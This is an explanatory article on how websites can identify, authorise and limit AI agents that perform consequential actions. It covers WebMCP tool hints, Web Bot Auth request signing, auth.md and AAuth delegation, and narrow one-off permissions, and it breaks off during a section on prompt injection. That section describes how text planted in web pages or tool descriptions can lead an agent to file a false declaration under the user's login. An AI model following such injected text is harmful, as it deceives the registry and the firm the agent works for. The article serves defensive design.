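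The WebMCP group discussed this problem in May. Johann Hofmann proposed a hint for whether an action is reversible. For example, an agent can undo a draft email but not a sent one. A calendar invitation that goes to other people was harder to classify. Victor Huang thought `openWorldHint` made no sense on the web, which is always open to outside parties, but Benjamin VanderSloot objected that adding an item to a shopping cart is not open in that sense. The group resolved only to collect use cases. `consequentialHint` came later. Chrome for Developers' security guidance from June lists two hints, and the 1 September version includes `consequentialHint` as the third.

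WebMCP has no equivalent of `idempotentHint`. If the connection drops after the agent has filed, the agent can't tell from the labels whether a second attempt would create a second declaration. The registry would have to explain in the description what happens on a second attempt or, more safely, have its server recognise duplicates.

### What use is a hint that may be false?

A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. When contributors reviewed the proposal for MCP's hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

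The specification kept the labels but called them all hints. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

The usual defence of this compromise is that hints help a client decide when to ask the user. They do if the client has a reason to trust the server. For example, a company that runs its own MCP servers can let agents call read-only tools freely and require approval for the rest. A wrong label on one of its tools is probably a mistake, which the company can correct.

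The defence mostly fails when the MCP server is unknown. A cautious client already asks the user before calling an unlabelled tool, so a label can only make a difference by persuading the client not to ask, which is what a dishonest server would want. Hosmer's rule and the compromise have much the same effect on when the client asks, because under either one it asks regardless of the label.

WebMCP's `consequentialHint` is more useful from an unfamiliar site than a hint that calls for less caution, because a site gains little by exaggerating the danger of its own tools. The client can rely on the warning when it is present, but can't assume a tool is safe when it is missing. The registry wants accurate filings, so it has good reason to set the hint. A shop may be less willing to set it if it expects to lose sales each time an agent stops to ask the user.

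Hofmann also argued for hints because they don't depend on the model's judgement. Farolino had suggested putting warnings in the tool's description, which would give the agent more context. But the model has to interpret a description, and Hofmann wanted something that still works where people trust the model less. Huang gave the example of a research agent that uses only read-only tools. Its software can remove every other tool from the list before the model sees it, so even a model that has followed injected text can't call them. This assumes that the read-only labels are accurate.

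A hint can't force the client to do anything. The registry can mark its filing tool as consequential, but the hint doesn't let it check whether the agent's software asked the director before filing. The Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running software in a restricted environment) for cases that need a guarantee. For a registry, the nearest equivalent is a confirmation step that its own server enforces.

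### Do people use the hints?

According to the same post, clients mostly use hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt, but many servers don't supply hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Most clients trust a server because the user chose to install it, and make no finer distinctions. With WebMCP, an agent can receive tools from any page it opens, so there is no install decision to rely on.

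When the post appeared, no MCP client let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in its approval prompts. The closest feature in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled, so a sizeable minority want to keep agents from changing anything. But the mode is a single switch that someone sets in advance, and the figure doesn't show whether labels on individual tools lead to better decisions. The other 83% may trust the tools, need to make changes, or not know the setting exists.

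Large companies want more labels than MCP has, while developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing. Contributors had five proposals open, including labels for secrets and for unsafe output. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, said of an early draft of one proposal that it wasn't clear how the new labels would change a client's behavior.

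## How can a website tell which agent sent a request?

The registry can't learn from WebMCP which agent is calling its filing tool, so it has to look at the request itself. Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name they give, the network address they come from, or a secret key they share with the site. None of these works well for agents that visit many sites.

### Why the older methods fail

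A user-agent string is a line of text in which a browser or program names itself. The sender writes it, so any program can copy the string of a well-known agent. Honest agents may also give a browser's name. For example, an agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, may identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly (Meunier and Major, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), six use Chrome-like strings and connect from home or local addresses, as a person would.

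A site can also compare the sender's IP address, which identifies its connection to the internet, with a list that the agent provider publishes. But many providers rent cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company, so the list is weak evidence of who was using an address. A provider can buy a block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier use. The list doesn't help if the agent runs in the director's browser and connects from the firm's office.

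An API key works between companies that already deal with each other. An agent that might visit any website would have to arrange a secret key with each one, and a key becomes harder to protect and replace as more sites hold it.

### Publishing keys and signing requests

With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests, and any site can check the signature without having dealt with the agent before. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. The group is behind schedule, since its page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, lists April 2026 as the target for sending a finished specification for approval.

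Suppose the agent provider in the example filing owns the domain `agent.example`.

1. The provider creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed path on its domain. This file is the key directory.
2. When the agent sends a request, the provider's software signs chosen parts of it and adds three headers, which are labelled lines that accompany an HTTP request. `Signature-Agent` says where to find the keys, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, and `Signature` contains the computed value.
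3. The registry's server fetches the key directory and picks out the key that the request names. It keeps a copy, so it doesn't have to fetch the directory for every request.
4. The server checks the signature with that key and makes sure it hasn't expired.

Meunier and Major's draft requires every signature to include these fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `@authority` or `@target-uri` | The host (the site's domain name) or the full address of the request |
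| `signature-agent` | The web address that leads to the agent's keys |
| `created` | The time of signing |
| `expires` | The time the signature stops being valid, preferably no more than 24 hours after signing |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key |
| `tag` | The fixed text `web-bot-auth` |

The site recognises the agent by the web address where its keys are published, so it still recognises the agent when the provider replaces a key. The provider publishes the new key next to the old one and later removes the old one. The site has to record which address published which key. If it looked keys up by fingerprint alone, it could attribute a request to an address that never published the key, and the owner of that address couldn't detect or stop it.

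If the provider's directory is unreachable and the registry has no stored copy of the key, the registry can't tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this as a separate result, "unverified". Otherwise, an outage at the provider would make all its agents look like impostors.

### The example filing, signed twice

Suppose the agent signs only what the draft requires, choosing to sign the host, `registry.example`, and setting the signature to expire in 24 hours. The signature doesn't cover the method, path or body, so it remains valid for any request to the registry during that time. Someone who copied it could attach it to a declaration with different answers, and the registry would still attribute that declaration to the provider's agent.

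Encryption hides the signature from most outsiders, but anyone who runs a proxy that handles the decrypted request, or who can read a log that records headers, could copy it. They would still need the firm's session or token to file in the firm's name, but the same proxy or log may expose that too.

Signing the full address instead of the host would limit the signature to one page of the registry's site, but anyone who copied it could still change the answers.

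Now suppose the agent also signs the method, the path and a digest of the body. The request might look like this, with line breaks added and descriptions in place of the long values:

```
POST /declarations HTTP/1.1
Host: registry.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:[digest of the declaration]:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
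    created=1796461200;expires=1796461500;
    keyid="[fingerprint of the public key]";
    nonce="[random value]";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:[computed value]:
```

The registry's server calculates the digest of the body it received and compares it with the one in the header. If someone changed the answer about open faults, the two digests differ. If they also replaced the digest, the signature check fails. It also fails if the request goes to another path or uses another method.

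Someone could still send an exact copy of the request before it expires, which here is five minutes after signing, and the registry might record the declaration twice. The nonce, a random value meant for a single use, prevents this if the registry stores each nonce and rejects any request that reuses one. The registry has to check and record the nonce in one step across all its servers. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together could both be accepted.

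Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic consists of GET requests, which normally have no body. To calculate a digest, an agent has to hold the whole body before sending it, and a general requirement would force this on agents that now send large bodies piece by piece. Making the digest optional is sensible for crawlers (programs that collect pages for search engines or AI training), but it doesn't suit the registry, because the registry's declarations contain just five short values and the body is the part most worth protecting.

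The registry can ask an agent to sign more of a request by answering with status 403 ("forbidden") and an `Accept-Signature` header, which lists the parts it wants signed and can include a nonce. If it receives the same signature or nonce more often than its policy allows, it can answer with status 429 ("too many requests") and ask for a new signature. But an agent that signs only the required fields still conforms to the draft, and its software may be unable to sign more. The registry would then have to refuse the filing or accept the weaker signature.

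Some agents already sign more than the minimum. The programmer Simon Willison published the headers of a request that ChatGPT's agent sent in August 2025. The signature covered the host, method and path, included a nonce and expired after an hour. It didn't cover a digest of the request body, but requests to open a page normally have no body, so the example doesn't show what the agent signs when it submits a form.

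A site can also let a proxy in front of its server do the checking and pass on the result. This saves work, but a registry that does so should find out whether the proxy compares the digest with the body.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A successful check shows the registry that someone with a key published at `agent.example` signed the listed parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised.

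Anyone can register a domain, including one that resembles a well-known provider's, and publish keys on it. If a provider uses one key for all its customers, a signature doesn't identify which customer the request came from, and neither does a shared API key. Delegation requires a separate credential. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity, so the sender may not be an agent. Like other credentials, a signature doesn't protect against prompt injection.

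If a provider's customers share a key and one of them files false declarations, the registry may have to either tolerate the declarations or block the provider's whole product. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide their users from the server. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports on a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Giving each person a signing key would also separate the accounts, but Meunier and Major warn that sites could use such keys to track people.

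Sometimes two companies handle the same request, for example when an agent uses a remote browser run by another company. Both can sign the request, and the browser company's signature can cover the agent's signature. The registry then has evidence that the browser company forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent authorised that company to act for it.

An agent with a bad reputation can abandon its web address and publish new keys at another. The draft is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. Signatures therefore work better for lists of approved agents than for lists of blocked ones. A blocked agent can return under a new address, but it can't pass as an approved agent without that agent's key.

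If someone steals a key, the provider can revoke it only by removing it from its directory and waiting for sites to refresh their copies. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, so a site that had just refreshed might accept the stolen key for almost another day.

A separate proposal would give sites more information about an agent. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) describe a "card" that a provider publishes about its agent. The card can include a name, contact details, a purpose, an expected number of requests, and whether a user triggers them. Sites could find cards through registries, which are public or private lists of web addresses that could be hosted on GitHub, for example. The provider writes its own card, so a dishonest provider can lie on it. The working group has not adopted the proposal.

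### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on remote machines, now signs its requests with keys published at chatgpt.com, according to *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

Other large companies have begun more cautiously, signing only some requests. On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its signatures, according to its *Changelog*. Not all requests from its agent, Google-Agent, are signed, so Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, domain records and user-agent strings, according to *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports findings by DataDome, a bot-detection company, that Meta started signing some requests from its Muse agent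 and a web indexer around 12 October without announcing it, and that few are signed so far.

The evidence for Amazon and Shopify is weaker. CHEQ, another company that sells bot protection, reports that Amazon has added signing to the browser it offers agent developers, and that Shopify signs its own bots and agents. Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, names the Amazon product's team as a partner on Web Bot Auth, which partly supports the claim about Amazon. CHEQ's dates may be unreliable, because it dates Google's signing to June, a month after Google published its instructions.

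Companies that sit between websites and their visitors do much of the checking. OpenAI says Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify ChatGPT's signatures automatically. Sites on Vercel need no extra settings to let the cloud browser in, but owners who use the other three may have to set a rule. OpenAI encourages sites that use HUMAN to allow the browser through sign-in and checkout. A site that agrees lets the agent reach both steps based on a signature that doesn't show what the user wanted.

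Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. A site that recognises the agent's signature must therefore still consider that the instructions could have come from any ChatGPT user.

Signatures also fail to identify the agents behind some write actions. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that a voluntary system doesn't work against agents that don't identify themselves. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that agents working in a customer's ordinary browser may look exactly like the customer.

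The working group's charter also limits its work to websites meant for people, excluding APIs and interfaces between agents. That includes a filing made through the registry's web page but not one made through the registry's API. The registry could check the same signatures on API filings, since they work on any HTTP request, but it can't assume that agents will send them.

### Will sites shut out unsigned software?

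Loosemore recommends the rule "No signature, no entry" for checking who sent a consequential request. Critics of Web Bot Auth fear that many sites will adopt such a rule and that it will favour large companies.

At the working group's meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, might use to see the prices shown to an anonymous shopper, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it. Gillmor expected impostors and sites to keep trying to outwit each other anyway, and thought the main effect of Web Bot Auth would then be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper thought commercial companies would be fine and wanted the group to focus on well-meaning independent operators with few resources. Meunier replied that the work was also meant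 to get bots fair access to the internet.

The group's charter addresses the danger, but in weaker terms than its draft. The *DRAFT Charter* required that the design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of software other than browsers. In the version approved on 23 October 2025, IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), the group promises to consider the burden on bots and sites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks", and to address the effects on the openness of the web. At the Montréal meeting twelve days later, David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

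The protocol lets anyone with a domain publish keys without approval. Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature, and that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

The objection applies more strongly to the lists that sites use to decide which agents to admit. OpenAI directs site owners to existing entries for ChatGPT in products from Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN. A small firm's agent could have an equally valid signature but no entry. The working group is unlikely to solve this, because its charter excludes assigning reputations to particular bots. Montti (2026) reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and browser makers support PACT, a Cloudflare protocol for deciding which agents to trust.

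*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that a bot register with an organisation called an anchor, which checks it against a published policy. The policy might require the bot to belong to a registered company, for example. The bot can then prove to a site that the anchor has accepted it, without revealing which bot it is. The site can limit how many requests each bot makes, but can't use the credential to single out a price checker and block it. The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting allots 40 minutes each to this proposal and to signatures (IETF, 2026).

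Anonymous credentials would shift gatekeeping to the anchors, which would decide which bots qualify. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors. They also accept that their system can't support audits of a bot's behaviour. That limitation seems acceptable for protecting bots that read public pages, but the registry needs to know which software filed a faulty declaration, so named signatures suit it better.

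Even so, the registry shouldn't refuse unsigned filings. Every firm has to file, and refusal would force a small firm that runs its own agent to switch to a recognised provider or go back to filing by hand. It also wouldn't stop an agent that uses the director's own browser. Loosemore also recommends limits on the action, such as asking the person again before anything irreversible, and the registry can apply those to every filing.

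## How does a website know whom the agent acts for and what it may do?

A valid Web Bot Auth signature lets the registry recognise the agent provider's software. The registry still has to connect the filing to the firm and find out what the director has allowed. OAuth can do both, but it works best when the site already recognises the application requesting access.

### Why OAuth consent suits first contact badly

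OAuth relies on a person to approve an application's request in a browser. The application first needs a client ID, which identifies it to the site. A developer usually gets one by registering the application with the site.

A client ID works only at the site that issued it. Hardt (2026) argues in *AAuth Protocol* that this was acceptable when developers decided in advance which services their software would call. But an agent may discover during a task that it needs a site nobody has connected it to.

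WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to developers, says in *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) that the site then usually refuses the agent's request. The agent either gives up or asks the user to open a browser, create an account, generate an API key and paste it back.

Extensions to OAuth solve part of the problem. MCP uses one that lets an agent's software obtain a client ID automatically. Hardt, who also co-wrote the OAuth 2.1 draft, objects that the agent gets a different ID at every server, so it has no identity it can carry between them. This matters less to the registry, where the firm already has an account and the director can sign in. The registry does, however, lack a standard way for an unfamiliar agent to start the process.

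### auth.md, step by step

WorkOS released auth.md in May 2026 to fill that gap. The name covers both a text file on the site's domain and the protocol that the file explains. WorkOS has changed the protocol since the launch. In the version that WorkOS's *For apps* documents, the example filing would go like this:

1. **Discovery.** The agent sends a request without a credential. The registry refuses it with status 401 ("unauthorized") and a header containing the address of a metadata file. That file leads to a second one, which lists the registration addresses and the methods the registry accepts. The auth.md file explains the same things in prose, for agents that arrive from a search result or from documentation.
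2. **Choice of method.** The agent can register with a signed statement from its provider, with the user's email address, or without naming a user. The registry decides which of these to accept.
3. **Registration.** The agent sends its choice to the registration address. The registry records the registration and, once its conditions are met, gives the agent an identity assertion, which is a statement signed by the registry that refers to this registration.
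4. **Credential.** The agent exchanges the assertion for an access token, which lasts an hour in WorkOS's examples. When the token expires, the agent can exchange the same assertion again, until the assertion expires too.
5. **Revocation.** The agent or an administrator can cancel a single token. This doesn't end the agent's access, because the assertion is still valid and the agent can get another token with it. To shut the agent out, the registry has to cancel the registration.

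### When the agent provider names the user

The signed statement from the provider is an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant), a format from an IETF draft. According to WorkOS's *For agent providers*, each ID-JAG is addressed to one site and expires after five minutes. It contains the provider's ID for the user, the time the user last signed in with the provider, and a verified email address or phone number.

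The registry accepts an ID-JAG only from a provider on its list of trusted providers. It checks the signature, makes sure it hasn't seen the same ID-JAG before, and rejects it if the director's last sign-in with the provider was too long ago, by default more than an hour. Then it looks for the director's account:

- If the registry has already linked the provider's ID for the director to an account, it admits the agent at once.
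- If an account has the same email address but no link to the provider, the director has to sign in at the registry and confirm the link.
- If there is no matching account, the registry can create one or refuse.

Requiring a sign-in for unlinked accounts prevents takeovers. Without it, any trusted provider could issue an ID-JAG with the director's email address and get into the firm's account.

In this route, the director agrees only to let the provider identify them to the registry. The ID-JAG that WorkOS documents has no field for what the agent may do, so the registry decides which scopes to grant. Once the link exists, the registry doesn't ask the director anything on later visits.

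WorkOS names OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor as examples of companies that could sign ID-JAGs, but that isn't evidence that they do. WorkOS's *Agent Registration* doesn't list ID-JAGs among the registration types that the company's hosted product supports.

### When the user passes on a code

The other route needs no help from the agent provider. The agent gives the registry the director's email address and receives a link and a six-digit code, which it shows to the director. The director opens the link, signs in to the registry and types the code there. The registry checks that the account's email address matches the one the agent gave, then issues the agent's first credential.

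At launch, the code went in the opposite direction. In the first published version of the source code and documentation for WorkOS's *auth.md*, the site emails the user a link to a page with the code, and the user reads that code to the agent. WorkOS's hosted product still has the user read the code to the agent, but no longer relies on email to deliver the link.

A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so its safety depends on the site limiting attempts. WorkOS recommends strict limits on attempts and codes that expire within ten minutes. AAuth, Hardt's protocol, requires codes with at least 40 bits of randomness, or about a trillion possible values, and also limits attempts.

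The email check stops someone who intercepts the code from attaching the agent to their own account, but a stranger's agent could still give the director's address and persuade the director to enter the code. Hardt describes a similar danger in AAuth and recommends an approval page that shows the agent, the site and the requested scope, so that users can recognise requests they didn't start. Hardt adds that contacting the user through an existing channel, such as a phone notification, is safer still.

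The site can withhold all credentials until the user enters the code, or it can let an agent register without naming anyone and immediately issue it a limited credential. In a sample response from WorkOS, such an agent can read public data but can't write data until a user claims the agent by entering a code. The registry could let an unclaimed agent check the format of a draft declaration but not file it.

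WorkOS's guide is inconsistent about what happens to the limited token after the claim. One passage tells sites to revoke it and issue a new one, but another describes the same token gaining the wider permissions. Anyone who had copied the token would then gain those permissions too, so the registry should revoke it.

| Route | Who identifies the user | What the agent can do before the user acts at the site | Whom the site relies on |
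|---|---|---|---|
| ID-JAG | The agent provider | Everything in its scopes, if the account is already linked | The provider, at every registration |
| Code, credential withheld | The site's own sign-in | Nothing | The user, to recognise the request before entering the code |
| Code, limited credential first | Nobody at first, then the site's own sign-in | Whatever the site allows unclaimed agents to do | Nobody at first, then the user, as above |

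None of these routes shows that the director may file for the firm. A verified email address shows only that someone controls a mailbox, and an employee who has left may still have an account. The registry has to establish authority from its own records, by linking the director's account to the firm and removing the link when the director leaves.

### Tokens that a thief can't use

An access token is normally a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. In AAuth, each agent has its own private key, and every token identifies the matching public key. The agent signs each request with the private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

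AAuth also separates the job of identifying the user from the job of running the agent. A person server, which the user chooses, identifies the user to sites and asks for the user's consent. AAuth has five modes, and in the one that best fits the registry, the filing would go as follows:

1. The agent asks the director's person server for a token that identifies the director to the registry. This token grants no permission to file.
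2. The agent presents it to the registry, which returns a signed description of the access that filing requires. The description should be valid for five minutes at most.
3. The agent takes the description to the person server, which asks the director and issues an authorisation token, valid for up to an hour.
4. The agent signs the filing request and sends it with the authorisation token.

The registry signs the description in the second step, so the agent can't substitute another site or widen the scope. The agent can still add its own explanation of why it needs access, which may be misleading. Hardt therefore requires the person server to distinguish the agent's text from the registry's when it asks the director.

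AAuth doesn't meet all of the registry's needs. Its tokens show that the same person has returned, but not that anyone has checked the person's legal identity. As with Web Bot Auth, an agent has to sign a digest of the declaration only if the registry requires it. In this mode, the tokens also hide the agent's identifier from the registry, because sites could use it to track the user. The registry would need a separate signature to learn which provider's software sent the filing.

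AAuth is an individual draft that had reached version 11 by September 2026. Hardt describes all four known implementations as exploratory. Hardt wrote in the first version that OAuth remains the right choice where its assumptions hold, for example, that applications are registered in advance and scopes are fixed.

### A prototype with trust levels

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built and tested a website where users set limits for each of their agents. The site relies on a separate authorisation service that a household or company can run itself.

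The user asks the service for a session key for an agent with high, medium or low trust. The service creates the key and gives the user its ID, and the user passes the ID to the agent. The agent fetches the key, which the service releases to it only once. To log in, the agent uses the key to compute a value from a random number that the website shows. The website gets the same key from the service, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

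The trust level determines how long the agent can work after its first access: two hours for high trust, one hour for medium trust and five minutes for low trust. The user also chooses which personal details each agent can read. For example, a low-trust agent might see the user's email address but not their phone number.

Kim and Kim ran each test five times for each condition and trust level, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the agent's model:

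| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Logging in with a correct or an incorrect key | Every correct key worked and every incorrect key failed |
| Reading permitted and forbidden details | The website returned the email address and refused the phone number |
| Fetching a key without permission, or twice | The service refused every time |
| Continuing after the time limit | The website ended every session |

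These results show that the access rules work as programmed. Kim and Kim ran only five trials, but more trials of the same kind would probably give the same results because ordinary code makes the decisions. They have not yet formally verified the design, and doing so could reveal combinations of requests that their tests missed.

The tests provide little evidence about whether an agent does what its user wants. In the website's mock purchase, the agent enters an item name and the user's address, card and phone number. The permissions tested cover those personal details, not the purchase itself. An agent with access to the card could order the wrong item without exceeding its permissions.

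Successful runs took 127 to 140 seconds on average. Runs in which the service rejected the key still took 99 seconds, which suggests the agent's own processing took most of the time. The whole system ran on one supercomputer, so a real deployment would add network delays.

### Permission for one declaration

A scope names a kind of action, but the director wants one particular declaration. The registry can narrow the gap by making the permission more specific, as these invented examples show:

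| Permission | What a mistaken or misled agent could still do |
|---|---|
| `declarations.write` | File any number of declarations for the firm, for any year |
| `declarations.file.2026` | File this year's declaration with any answers, perhaps more than once |
| One declaration for this firm and year | File it once, with any answers |
| One declaration with these exact answers | File what the director approved |

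The first three permissions allow the agent's decision about the worn guard, and they would also allow a false answer caused by prompt injection. Narrower permissions limit the number of wrong filings, but only the last one can prevent a wrong answer, and only if the director notices the mistake before approving.

Ordinary scopes are short strings and can't hold this much detail. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2022), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, propose a structured alternative, which has since become a Proposed Standard of the IETF. An application asks for a token with a list called `authorization_details`, in which each entry describes access to one type of resource. For the filing, an entry could look like this:

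```
{
  "type": "safety_declaration",
  "actions": ["file"],
  "registration_number": "[the firm's number]",
  "year": 2026,
  "uses": 1,
  "declaration_digest": "[digest of the approved answers]"
}
```

The registry has to define and enforce most of these fields itself. Its server would compare the digest with the declaration it receives, and would check and record the use in one step, as with a nonce.

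The permission could last 15 minutes, because the agent needs it only after the director has approved the answers. The agent can prepare the draft with a separate token that allows reading and drafting, perhaps for a working day.

This suits a declaration with five values that a firm files once a year. It would defeat the purpose of an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases, because the user would have to approve each one. Hardt also objects that the application and the site must agree in advance on the fields for every type of action. That works for one site, but an agent that visits arbitrary sites would have to handle a different set of fields at each.

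### Permission for a task

AAuth offers missions for agents that need more freedom. A mission is a plain-language description of the task. The agent proposes it, and the user or the person server can change it before approving it. *AAuth-Mission* (2026) traces the idea to the military doctrine of mission command, in which commanders give subordinates an objective. *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* welcomes missions as an answer to the earlier criticism that AAuth had no way to govern a task as a whole.

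The director might approve this mission: "File the firm's 2026 safety declaration. Ask me about any fault that is not fully repaired." Each time the agent asks for access, the person server compares the request with the mission and the record of the agent's actions so far. It can ask the director or leave the decision to an automated system, including another AI agent. In Hardt's example, someone who knows the purpose of a weekend trip can judge whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable, but a scope isn't enough to decide this.

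A mission's approved text can't change. Tokens contain a digest of that text, so the person server can't later attach the tokens to a different mission. But the agent can propose updates to the task. Hardt warns that an agent could start with a modest mission and widen it in steps that each look harmless, and recommends showing the user the accumulated changes.

For the filing, though, neither the person server nor the registry has enough information to check the declaration against the instruction about faults. The person server has the instruction but doesn't normally see the declaration, because the agent sends it straight to the registry. The registry receives the declaration but only the digest of the mission. If the agent files "no open faults" when it should have asked about the guard, the person server can confirm that filing a declaration fits the mission, and the registry can confirm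 that the agent has permission to file, but neither can detect the mistake.

A mission also restricts the agent less firmly than its fields may suggest. The protocol doesn't enforce the list of approved tools, and the list of approved sites is only a record. The actual restriction is that the person server can refuse to issue tokens.

R3, a companion to AAuth, makes the tokens more precise. In *AAuth Explorer*, an interactive guide, an agent requests operations by the names the site's interface uses, and the token lists those granted. This is clearer than a broad scope, but "file a declaration" still describes a kind of action rather than a specific filing.

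*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in, argues that agents should act under explicit delegation that keeps them distinguishable from their users. It also warns that people who get too many consent requests will approve them without reading. This is a reason not to ask the director to approve every step, but it doesn't rule out asking about the one step that puts a statement on public record.

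### Withdrawing permission

The director may change their mind before the agent files. If the agent registered with an ID-JAG, the director can withdraw the delegation in the provider's product. The provider then sends the registry a signed notice, and the registry cancels every credential it issued for that user through that provider. If the agent registered with a code, there may be no provider to send a notice, so the registry needs its own page where the director can cancel the registration.

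With AAuth, the person server notifies the registry of a revocation directly. If the registry has no address for these notices, or the notice doesn't arrive, the authorisation token works until it expires, which can take up to an hour. An agent token that a site accepts on its own can last 24 hours, and the site can't receive a revocation for it.

The registry also has to check for revoked tokens. WorkOS's hosted product lets a site verify an access token's signature and expiry date without contacting WorkOS, which is quick but doesn't detect revocation. WorkOS also offers an online check that does detect it, and for a consequential filing this is worth the extra request. Kim and Kim's tests cover expiry but not revocation.

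A permission that works only once and expires after 15 minutes leaves little to revoke. After the agent has filed a declaration, revoking its permission can only stop it from sending another.

### Should agent providers vouch for their users?

WorkOS encourages agent providers to sign ID-JAGs on the grounds that doing so makes the provider "the identity broker for every service a user's agent touches". The provider's product would contain the consent prompt, the list of delegations and the revocation controls. Critics could reasonably see that as a reason to avoid the arrangement.

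The privacy objection is fairly weak when the provider runs the agent on its own servers, because it can already see which sites the agent visits and what it submits. The greater danger is that the provider could act without the user. Once the director has linked the accounts, the registry accepts new ID-JAGs from the provider, and the provider itself reports when the director last signed in. Someone who stole the provider's signing key could pose as any linked director at every site that trusts the provider. WorkOS warns that compromising a trusted provider compromises every delegation through it.

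People already accept a similar risk when they use a Google account to sign in to other sites. But an agent provider also supplies the software that writes the requests, so one company would both identify the user and control what the user appears to request.

Trust lists also favour established providers, as the lists for Web Bot Auth do. WorkOS replies that any agent that can read an auth.md file can use the code route. That reply holds where a site offers both routes, but the protocol lets a site support only ID-JAGs.

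AAuth's person server reduces the agent provider's power. It doesn't tell the provider how many sites it has notified of a revocation, since this would reveal something about where the user's agent has been. However, the person server sees every site and scope the agent requests through it, and someone who stole its signing key could forge identities at every site that accepts it. Users can switch to another person server, but if most of them keep whichever one their agent provider suggests, separating it from the provider won't achieve much. A firm could run its own authorisation service, as Kim and Kim propose, though few small firms would want to maintain one.

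The registry can accept ID-JAGs for reading and drafting, but require the director to sign in at the registry before the agent files. Each firm would need one sign-in a year, and a stolen provider key alone would not be enough to put a false declaration on the register.

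## How can text an agent reads make it submit the wrong thing?

Even when the director has signed in at the registry and the agent holds a token for a single declaration, the agent still has to work out what to declare. To do so, it reads the firm's inspection reports and email, and the registry's guidance. Other people wrote much of that text. Someone who wants the register to show no open faults could write something that leads the agent to file a false answer, without having to steal the token.

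### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from other text

An agent's software gives the model one long text containing the agent provider's standing instructions, the director's request, descriptions of the available tools and everything the agent has read so far. Google (2026) explains in security guidance for developers whose agents use WebMCP that the model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens. The software can label the parts, and developers can train a model to give more weight to those labelled as coming from the provider or the user, but the model only learns a tendency to do so. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures and defences, concludes that such training reduces the risk without removing it.

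The agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads. The registry's guidance is a set of instructions that the director wants it to follow. Some pages address agents directly for good reasons. A report on prompt injection by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a note asking AI agents not to follow the malicious examples in it.

An agent that follows injected text during a write action can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer, which the user may notice, because the site receives the agent's request under the user's own login and changes its records. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) compares such an agent to a "confused deputy", a term from an old case in computer security. A compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and it overwrote that file when a user named it as the destination for the compiler's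 output. The permission came from one party and the file name from another, and nothing checked that the two belonged together. Similarly, an agent can use the director's login to carry out an action suggested on a stranger's page.

The separation browsers keep between sites doesn't stop text on one site from changing what an agent submits on another, because the agent's job involves reading one and acting on the other. Sites also check that a request came from their own form, but an agent passes this check because it fills in the genuine form.

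### Three routes into the agent

| Route | How it could affect the example filing | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a tool's description | The agent visits a parts supplier's page to check a delivery date, and a tool there tells it how to answer the registry | The owner of any site the agent opens |
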